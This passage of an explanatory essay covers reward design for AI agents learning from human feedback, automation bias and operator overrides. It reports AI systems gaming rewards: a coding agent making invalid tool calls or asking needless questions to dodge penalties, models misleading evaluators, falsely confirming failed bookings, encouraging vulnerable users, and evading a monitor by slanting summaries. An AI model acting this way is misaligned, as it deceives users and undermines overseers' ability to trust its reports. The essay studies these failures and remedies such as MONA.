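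With the invented times above, this reward would be proportional to the time saved or lost, because an accepted suggestion saves 15 seconds and a rejected one wastes 5, the same three-to-one ratio as in the reward. Now suppose that one accepted suggestion in twenty contains a fault that takes ten minutes to find. These faults add an average of 30 seconds of work per accepted suggestion, twice the time it saved, but the reward for each acceptance is still +0.75.

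Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next training step. That allows at least twelve on-policy revisions a day, compared with about four a year for the hospital that waits 90 days for its outcomes. But a keystroke carries little information. Unlike the written hints in Composer 2.5's training, it doesn't show what would have been better.

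Cursor reports that the new model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate, but it doesn't publish the acceptance rates themselves. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit would then be that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions, which Cursor had set out to achieve. The figures aren't evidence that the accepted code got better.

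Hiding some suggestions can raise the acceptance rate a good deal, even if the remaining suggestions are unchanged. In one calculation, Mozannar and colleagues apply a filter that hides 52.9 per cent of past suggestions, 91.3 per cent of which programmers had rejected. They estimate that the acceptance rate would rise from 22.5 to 45.6 per cent, but expect that to be too high. If we subtract the hidden suggestions that programmers had accepted from the accepted total, the new rate is about 38 per cent.

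Rewarding acceptance can even favour worse suggestions. If each line of a seven-line function has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the whole function has only a 48 per cent chance. A model trained to maximise acceptance should therefore offer one line at a time. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 164 programming problems, using the correct solution cut off at every possible point as the candidate suggestions. When the prompt already contained some of the code, their acceptance model gave its highest score to a fragment from the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems. In at least 40, the highest score went to the first token alone, which might be just the word "return". The effect didn't appear when the prompt contained only a description of the task, and the model may have picked up this bias from Copilot, because it was trained only on Copilot's suggestions.

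Cursor's real reward is more complicated than the simplified one and takes the size of the suggestion into account. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, show what such a reward can look like for ordinary typing. It credits an accepted suggestion with the letters it saves, L, and charges every suggestion for the effort of looking at it. With their standard settings, a suggestion is worth showing when:

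p > 0.077 + 0.115/L

The threshold is about 19 per cent for a single letter and 9 per cent for ten, so long suggestions are no longer automatically at a disadvantage. But the better-designed reward didn't lead to faster typing. With a simulated user who made no mistakes, Chitnis and colleagues found no evidence that reinforcement learning beat a simple fixed threshold. They also timed nine people, who lost about 10 milliseconds on a suggestion that matched what they were typing and 50 on one that didn't, regardless of its length. Earlier research they cite found that people often like suggestions that slow them down. Someone may reasonably accept a suggestion because it saves effort, but then the acceptance rate doesn't measure speed.

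### An agent that edits the code itself

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code, while the user directs it and reacts to the results. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the Tab method to this agent. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it for regressions. It can release a new version every five hours.

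The post doesn't list the reactions that make up the reward. It does say that part of the reward comes from the edits the agent makes, and it reports how Composer 1.5 changed in comparisons with live users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a keystroke, because the user has had time to change their mind. But faulty code can also stay if nobody notices the fault. The figures are again the company's own, and the two about quality are modest.

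The same post describes two things that went wrong. The first involved tool calls, the requests by which the agent reads a file or runs a command. Cursor used to discard any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learnt to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and thus avoided a negative reward.

Examples discarded from the training data can still shape an agent's behaviour. Suppose the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and the agent has a one-in-five chance of success on a hard task. A real attempt then averages −0.6, while a broken call is discarded and so is neither rewarded nor penalised. Each failure makes real attempts less probable and the alternatives, including broken calls, more probable. Cursor corrected this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

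The second fault was that Composer learnt to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. If an edit has a 40 per cent chance of going well, and the rewards are again +1 and −1, making the edit earns an average of −0.2 and asking earns an average of 0. Tab's reward has the same structure, with 0 for silence, but there it does what the designer wants because silence, unlike a question, doesn't take up the programmer's time.

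Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The company noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward until that share was stable. It doesn't give the new formula.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because users are trying to get something done and will complain, which effectively turns each attempt to cheat into a bug report. That seems right for both of these faults, which left users with nothing useful and showed up in simple counts. The argument is less reassuring for code that looks fine but isn't, because a satisfied user has no reason to complain.

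### Answers that persuade

Developers train most language models partly to give answers that people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

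The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Automatic rewards stood in for human approval. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

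Real people then judged the results. Thirty-five people judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgements. Approval rose in every case, while the correctness of the answers and programs barely changed.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
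|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward learned from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, with a reward learned from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, with the two simplest tests as the reward | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after the model was trained than before, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't getting lazy. The answers had become harder to check. The trained model invented statistics that sounded authoritative, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. Its faulty programs were more tangled, but in the examples that Wen and colleagues examined, they still passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers and its wrong ones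 misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators were short of time, although a dispatcher with another alarm sounding is short of time too.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked at ratings from the users themselves, such as a thumbs up. Other language models simulated all the users. In one setting, a user asked for help booking a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learnt to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

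In another setting, users described a harmful habit and some rewarded encouragement. The model learnt to encourage those users even when they were only 2 per cent of the total, while still giving the others sensible advice. Targeting them slightly raises the average reward. Suppose those users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that gives everyone honest advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while one that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it rewards averages 1. The gain is tiny, but the reward includes no penalty for encouraging the 2 per cent.

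Williams and colleagues tried remedies that only partly worked. They mixed in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training data, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learnt to talk users out of the trip instead.

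Paid evaluators may be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge it. A dispatcher who is advised by the same agent for months is more like a user, because the agent has a record of which wording and which hour of the shift led the dispatcher to approve.

More recent work suggests that newer training hasn't removed the problem. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top rating after RLHF, a 48 per cent increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent on the Marketplace benchmark, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.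 The paper doesn't trace the flattery to a particular reward, so the episode shows only that such behaviour can reach the public.

Replacing the person with a machine doesn't help by itself. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to simulate the environments in which agents work, with another AI model as the judge. The paper reports "reward hacking through self-praise", which the researchers countered by tying part of the reward to a rule-based check of correctness that the judge's biases couldn't affect. This works where a rule can recognise a correct answer, as tests can for code, but there is no answer key for a dispatcher's plan for tomorrow evening.

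### Waiting for the outcome

One remedy is to delay the reward until the operator has seen what happened. If users rated the booking assistant after their journey, a false confirmation would earn a very low rating. A code editor could wait a week and check whether an accepted suggestion was still in the code. Liang and colleagues proposed a variant in 2025 that shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they give their rating.

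The obvious drawback is delay, since an on-policy learner that waits a week for feedback instead of two hours makes 84 times fewer revisions. Jackson and colleagues expect longer waits anyway, because agents will work for hours before the user looks at anything. They think feedback will be rarer but clearer, since the user will judge a finished result.

When the reward comes later, the agent also has a reason to influence what happens in the meantime. Williams and colleagues tested a setting where users asked whether to try something harmful, and those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learnt to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, but the same incentive would exist wherever an agent can influence the outcome on which someone will judge it.

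### Rewarding a forecast

The opposite remedy is to reward each step immediately, based on what an overseer expects it to lead to. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action their overseer would rate most highly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval ("myopic" means short-sighted).

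An ordinary agent maximises r + γV(s′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A MONA agent instead maximises r + A, where A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing the result. In effect the agent's discount factor is 0, and all the foresight comes from the overseer.

One of the paper's test environments shows the difference. An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole, and the task ends when it detects a box falling in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. The table adds invented step counts and approvals, and a third plan in which the agent moves the second box aside to open a shortcut that the overseer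 hasn't noticed.

| Plan | Steps | Total reward | Overseer's approval of the first move | MONA score for the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push one box along the usual route | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Block the camera, then push in both boxes | 25 | 1.75 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Move the second box aside and use the short cut | 6 | 0.94 | 0 | −0.01 |

An agent that maximises total reward blocks the camera so that it can collect the reward for a second box. The MONA agent takes the usual route, because the second box's reward comes later and so doesn't count towards the first move. The overseer doesn't need to know about this trick, as long as they see no point in pushing a box towards the camera.

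But the overseer sees no point in the short cut either. If somebody made the camera impossible to block, the ordinary agent would find the short cut and earn 0.94, while the MONA agent would stay at 0.90. Farquhar and colleagues give a real example from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. One of AlphaGo's moves looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant, and a MONA agent would probably never have learnt it.

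How much an agent loses by being short-sighted depends on the task. In autocomplete, Chitnis and colleagues compared the best short-sighted and far-sighted policies for 500 common words. The two disagreed in at most about 2 per cent of states, so an agent that considered only the next suggestion would lose little.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three experiments, giving both the same rewards at each step. In the grid task, the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. Cheating became more likely as the agent planned further ahead. When they added random errors to the overseer's forecasts, the agent had to plan a little further ahead to succeed, but even with large errors, it did the job without cheating at some planning distance.

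In the second experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learnt to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as a set of tests that all had the same answer. Its code passed these but did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

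The third involved simulated loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learnt to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, and then to base its decision on that description. The monitor caught almost none of this. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

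The loan task also shows why the overseer must not look at results. In a variation, a fixed copy of the model completed each application, and the researchers used its score as the approval. The hidden signals returned because a slanted summary now immediately earned higher approval. Regularly correcting the overseer's forecasts against real outcomes might bring back some of the same incentive, more slowly.

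MONA would remove the grid agent's reason to wait until its dispatcher is in a hurry. The easier acceptance comes later, so it doesn't count toward the reward for waiting, and a dispatcher who forecasts the effect of waiting has no reason to approve of it. The agent would still have a reason to make its current proposal sound better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and they give flattery as an example. The persuasive arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment are also single-step cheating, as is a false confirmation of a booking. Asking the agent to explain its proposals can make the problem worse, since an explanation gives it another chance to persuade.

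MONA also needs steps small enough for the overseer to judge. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it, as it did in the loan example.

A programmer who presses Tab to accept a code suggestion is making a kind of forecast, because they usually haven't run the code yet. They judge it at a glance, and a dispatcher who has got used to saying yes does the same. MONA can't make up for such hasty judgements, because the agent's foresight is only as good as the judgement of the person who approves each step, and people are prone to automation bias.

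## Do operators correct the agent, or follow it?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Operators also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Either mistake affects the outcome and ends up in the records an agent learns from. How often people make each one varies a great deal between workplaces.

### Car parts and cardboard boxes

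At an American retailer of replacement car parts, buyers decide what the shops stock. The company introduced software that forecast demand for each part in each shop and flagged poor sellers for removal. The buyers, who are the merchants mentioned earlier, could keep a flagged part, and they overrode 71 per cent of the recommendations. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured the cost of these overrides in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer honoured the overrides in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random. The experiment ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

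Shops that honoured the overrides were 5.77 per cent less profitable. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent for parts in their growth stage, which are new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which make up most of the range.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think that buyers use suppliers' knowledge to make up for the software's lack of data on new parts. Dealerships repair cars under warranty with parts from the original manufacturers, so those manufacturers see demand for a new part long before independent retailers do. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers talk about this kind of information all the time.

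Packing workers in Alibaba's warehouses refuse far less often. An algorithm tells them which items to put in which box, and they depart from its instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*). Sometimes the worker has a better solution. The algorithm ignores that some items fold or compress, so a coat may fit into a smaller box than the one it chose. At other times the worker can't carry out the instructions exactly, or doesn't want to. According to slides by Imdahl, workers who changed the box chose a larger one about three-quarters of the time, and packing then took about 50 per cent longer.

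In this study, Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or an adjusted one. Among the packages whose instructions they targeted, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, which is the 19.3 per cent reduction in non-adherence mentioned earlier. Workers still switched boxes for nearly a quarter of these packages, so the new algorithm predicted only some of the refusals.

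### Why operators refuse

The buyers with news from suppliers and the worker with the folded coat had private information. Other operators refuse because they have different aims. Sun and colleagues suspect that workers choose larger boxes partly to save effort, even though larger boxes waste the company's time and money. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite similar behaviour among doctors, who reorder their work to group similar tasks. This saves them the effort of switching but may make them less productive in the long run.

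Some people also prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is better, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In one laboratory experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, experts were especially likely to trust their own judgement over advice. In another, people became more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its output. Letting operators adjust the agent's advice might therefore make them reject it less often, even if the advice is no more accurate.

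*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises a study of managers at a large retailer and reports that they improved forecasts by overriding the software when there was little past data or conditions were very uncertain. They could also make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or their incentives conflicted with accuracy.

### Following wrong advice

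In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to an adviser with a poor record. They gave 123 students 30 difficult two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with the language model GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student's group, the model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had been unsure about.

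Students switched to the model's answer 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time and 61 per cent if it had been wrong all four times. They had clearly noticed its record, but most followed it even when it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, since the students had little confidence in their first answers. The researchers found no sign that the model was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer. Students were right on the last question 51 per cent of the time before talking to the model and 47 per cent afterwards.

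In the later experiments, people given feedback followed a model with a good record 67 per cent of the time and one with a bad record 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38 and 48 per cent, so a bad record no longer made people less likely to follow the model. A dispatcher's job is closer to working without feedback, because the dispatcher may wait hours for the result of an accepted plan and never learn how a rejected one would have turned out.

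GPT-4.5 was instructed to argue for wrong answers, unlike an ordinary decision-support agent. But Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can also make wrong answers more persuasive. The students were also poor at telling honest error from deliberate deception. Those whose adviser was always wrong thought the two were about equally likely.

Professionals follow wrong advice too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers invented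 the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real product would mislead its users.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect in pathology. Experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25 per cent, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and giving up a right answer in 38. The paper therefore puts the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent (38 out of 560). But the 560 include cases where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so experts who were right must have switched more often than that when the AI disagreed with them. Time pressure did not change the rate but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

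In other experiments, people resist the AI more than they follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. When an AI contradicted their first answer, both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, but no more willing to accept correct advice. Their training may have helped them resist bad advice without helping them recognise good advice.

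The differences between studies partly reflect who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that didn't find the bias all used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists are a clear exception, so expertise alone doesn't prevent automation bias.

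The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If a control-room screen let dispatchers accept a plan with one click but required a form to reject it, its records would therefore overstate how much the dispatchers agree with the plans.

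### Can the pair beat both of its members?

An operator and an agent together can do better than the agent alone only if the operator corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose the agent is right in a share p of cases. The operator replaces a share c of its wrong answers with right ones, and a share d of its right answers with wrong ones. The pair is then right in this share of cases:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

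This is greater than p only when:

c/d > p/(1 − p)

To help an agent that is right 73 per cent of the time, an operator must be more than about 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The ratio must be above 9 for an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time, and above 99 for one that is right 99 per cent of the time. As an agent improves, an operator who used to help can therefore begin to do harm, even if the rates at which they correct and spoil answers stay the same.

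*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best summary of the older evidence, is consistent with this. It analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It combined different kinds of results using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

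On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems.

Two tasks from one study show the contrast. Both used the same procedure, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in each.

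| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people who can barely detect fake reviews have little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

The average loss varied by period and kind of work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. Tasks that involved choosing between set options showed a loss, while creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small average gain that could have been due to chance. About 85 per cent of the results came from such choices between options, which resemble a dispatcher's decision more than writing does.

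A newer analysis covers generative AI, including language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract their results, and the analysis updates automatically as new papers appear. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
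|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second figure for generative AI is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Even so, the results of two nearly separate sets of studies agree, so the loss is unlikely to have been specific to older technology.

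In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned doctors to use either a language model or only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the 50 doctors, who worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases favour a model, though, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to record.

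The benefit can also depend on the doctor's experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

Some human-AI pairs do outperform both members. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with the help of a conventional planning algorithm, a language model or both. People who saw the language model's recommendation, which itself drew on the algorithm's, did 10.2 per cent better than either people with only the algorithm or the language model with only the algorithm, whichever did better. The comparison covers three simulated stock problems, so it shows that such gains are possible but not how common they are.

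An agent can help operators reject its mistakes by indicating when it is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each correct 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more likely a person and the AI together were to outperform either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Both results make sense if many systems' stated confidence has little to do with whether they are right.

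Dividing a task between a person and an AI may help more than having each make the whole decision. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### What happens to the operator's skill

These experiments mostly compare people with and without AI over a short period. In a workplace, months of assistance may change what operators can do without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth that can become cancerous.

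The researchers compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after they began using it regularly. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −10.5 to −1.6). In an analysis that also included patients' age and sex, exposure to AI was associated with lower odds of finding one (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

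The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall. The researchers emphasise this limitation themselves, according to a press release on Scimex. Something else, such as the mix of patients or the workload, could have changed between the two periods. The study was also short. It ran at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, and routine use of AI began in late 2021, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. A fall within a few months might reflect less careful searching when the AI was off, which doctors could perhaps reverse quickly, rather than a lasting loss of skill.

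By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets the study's results as a reassuring sign for AI-assisted colonoscopy. Doctors might learn from the places an AI marks, or they might stop searching elsewhere, and both could happen in the same hospital.

Designers can also try to preserve skill directly. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as driving, where a program's steering is often blended with the driver's. This blend resembles the effective policy, except that the mixing happens within a single movement. The driver also faces a credit-assignment problem, because the program may have caused a good turn.

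Their method estimates how much a person could learn in each situation:

learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

A racing driver might score 90 with help and 88 without it on a straight, 80 and 40 on a fast bend, and 10 and 8 after a bad skid. The driver would learn most on the bend, where help makes the most difference, because the straight is too easy and the skid is too hard. The program looks for routes that combine high learnability with good performance, and it reduces its help where learnability is high.

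Srivastava and colleagues tested this on 60 people in a driving simulator, half racing and half parking. Everyone drove alone at the start and the end. In between, they practised with the new method, with ordinary blended assistance or with no help. In racing, lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with blended assistance. They improved even more with unassisted practice, but with more than twice as many collisions. In parking, the new method's advantage was clearest when the car started at an unfamiliar angle, although blended assistance was safer during practice.

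The participants were learners in sessions of about an hour. The experiments show that people can still learn while being assisted, but don't test whether the method would preserve an experienced operator's skills over years.

### Yesterday's data and today's operator

Both quantities in the adherence-aware model can change. The adherence level, θ, changes with trust, and the baseline policy changes as the operator gains or loses skill. Adherence can change quickly. When Jones and colleagues' adviser was right half the time, the share of students who gave way to it in a disagreement fell from 77 per cent in the first conversation to 54 per cent in the fourth.

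An agent that estimates θ from a whole year of logs will lag behind changes in the operator's behavior. Suppose a dispatcher considers ten proposals a day, and the share they accept rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.7 over a year. The average for the year is 0.55, which is 0.15 too low by the end. An average over the last 30 days is only about 0.01 too low, but it has a standard error of about 0.03 because it uses only 300 cases. The designer has to choose how much old data to include, since more data reduces the standard error but older data reflects how the operator used to behave.

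A change in the baseline is harder to see, because the log no longer records what the operator would do alone. In the earlier example, dispatchers opened a line in 60 per cent of cases before the agent was introduced and in 80 per cent when it recommended doing so, which implied a θ of 0.5. If they have since learned from the agent and would now open the line in 75 per cent of cases without a recommendation, the log would still show 80 per cent, but the true θ would be (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.2.

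Loss of skill can even make an agent look better. In another invented example, the recommended action is worth 10 and the dispatcher's own choice is worth 6 in January. With θ at 0.5, the pair averages 8, so the advice adds 2. By June the dispatcher is out of practice and chooses actions worth 4, while θ has risen to 0.8. The pair now averages 8.8, and the advice appears to add 4.8. The agent has not improved, but the company would lose much more if the agent failed.

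Randomly withholding advice, as in the encouragement design described earlier, would reveal the current baseline and give the dispatcher some practice. It suits cases where a mistake does little damage.

Standard corrections for old data don't solve the problem. Importance sampling can adjust for a change in what the agent proposes, because the designer knows the probabilities under the old and new policies. But nobody knows the probabilities of the dispatcher's responses, either in January or now. The agent and the dispatcher also keep adapting to each other. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, found that 84 per cent of the papers they reviewed covered adaptation in both directions, but several of the experiments they list had ten participants or fewer.

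### Which overrides should the agent learn from?

An override is evidence against the agent's proposal if operators override wrong proposals more often than right ones. That evidence can be useful even when overrides make the final decisions worse. Suppose an agent chooses between two options and is right 90 per cent of the time, and the operator overrides 30 per cent of its wrong choices and 10 per cent of its right ones. The final choice is then right 84 per cent of the time, down from 90. But the agent was wrong in 25 per cent of the cases the operator overrode, compared with 10 per cent overall.

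An agent would learn the wrong answer three times out of four if it copied these overrides, but it could improve if it used them to choose which cases to re-examine. Acceptances are less informative, because the agent was right in 92 per cent of the cases that the operator accepted, hardly more than the 90 per cent it began with. If the operator overrode right and wrong choices equally often, neither overrides nor acceptances would give any information about whether the agent was right.

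The field studies suggest that overrides are most useful when operators know something the agent doesn't, as with new car parts, items that fold, and forecasts with little past data. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two pricing experiments with around 700,000 products at a large European online retailer. Some human price changes improved results and others harmed them. An algorithm could predict which, so the company could block the harmful changes and still use the experts' knowledge. A grid operator that wants dispatchers to make the final decision can't block their overrides, but it could use such predictions to decide how much weight each override gets in training.

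Refusals need separate treatment when the operator's aim differs from the agent's. If a worker takes a larger box to save effort, the agent shouldn't learn that the items don't fit in the smaller one. The refusal may still show that the designer left the worker's effort out of the reward. If an operator refuses because they distrust algorithms in general, the refusal helps predict whether they will accept the next proposal, but it isn't evidence about the proposal's quality.

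The car-parts retailer could tell the difference because it ignored some overrides at random and observed the results. Where ignoring overrides would be too dangerous, a company can collect the operator's knowledge before the agent decides. George Mason University describes one such plan for the retailer, in which buyers would choose which products to stock and the algorithm would distribute them among the shops.

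## What have data centres, power grids and air traffic control found?

Buyers at the car-parts retailer overrode software they disagreed with. Operators at Google's data centres had learnt from their software's advice but complained that following it took too much work, so Google let the system act for itself. Power grids have mostly stopped short of this, and in air traffic control the software in use doesn't even suggest what to do.

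### Cooling a data centre

In 2016, Google and DeepMind, its AI research company, introduced software that recommended ways to save energy on cooling. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the software's successor, which controls the cooling equipment directly.

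Every five minutes, the new system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system chooses the combination predicted to use the least energy while staying within a set of safety limits, and sends it to the data centre. A local control system checks the settings against its own limits before applying them.

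If the earlier software had given advice every five minutes, and each recommendation had taken ten minutes to check and carry out, operators would have needed 48 hours to act on one day's advice. Operators said the advice had taught them better practices, such as spreading the load over more machines instead of fewer, but they wanted the savings without the manual work. When people skip advice because they have no time for it, their refusals are not evidence of how good the advice was.

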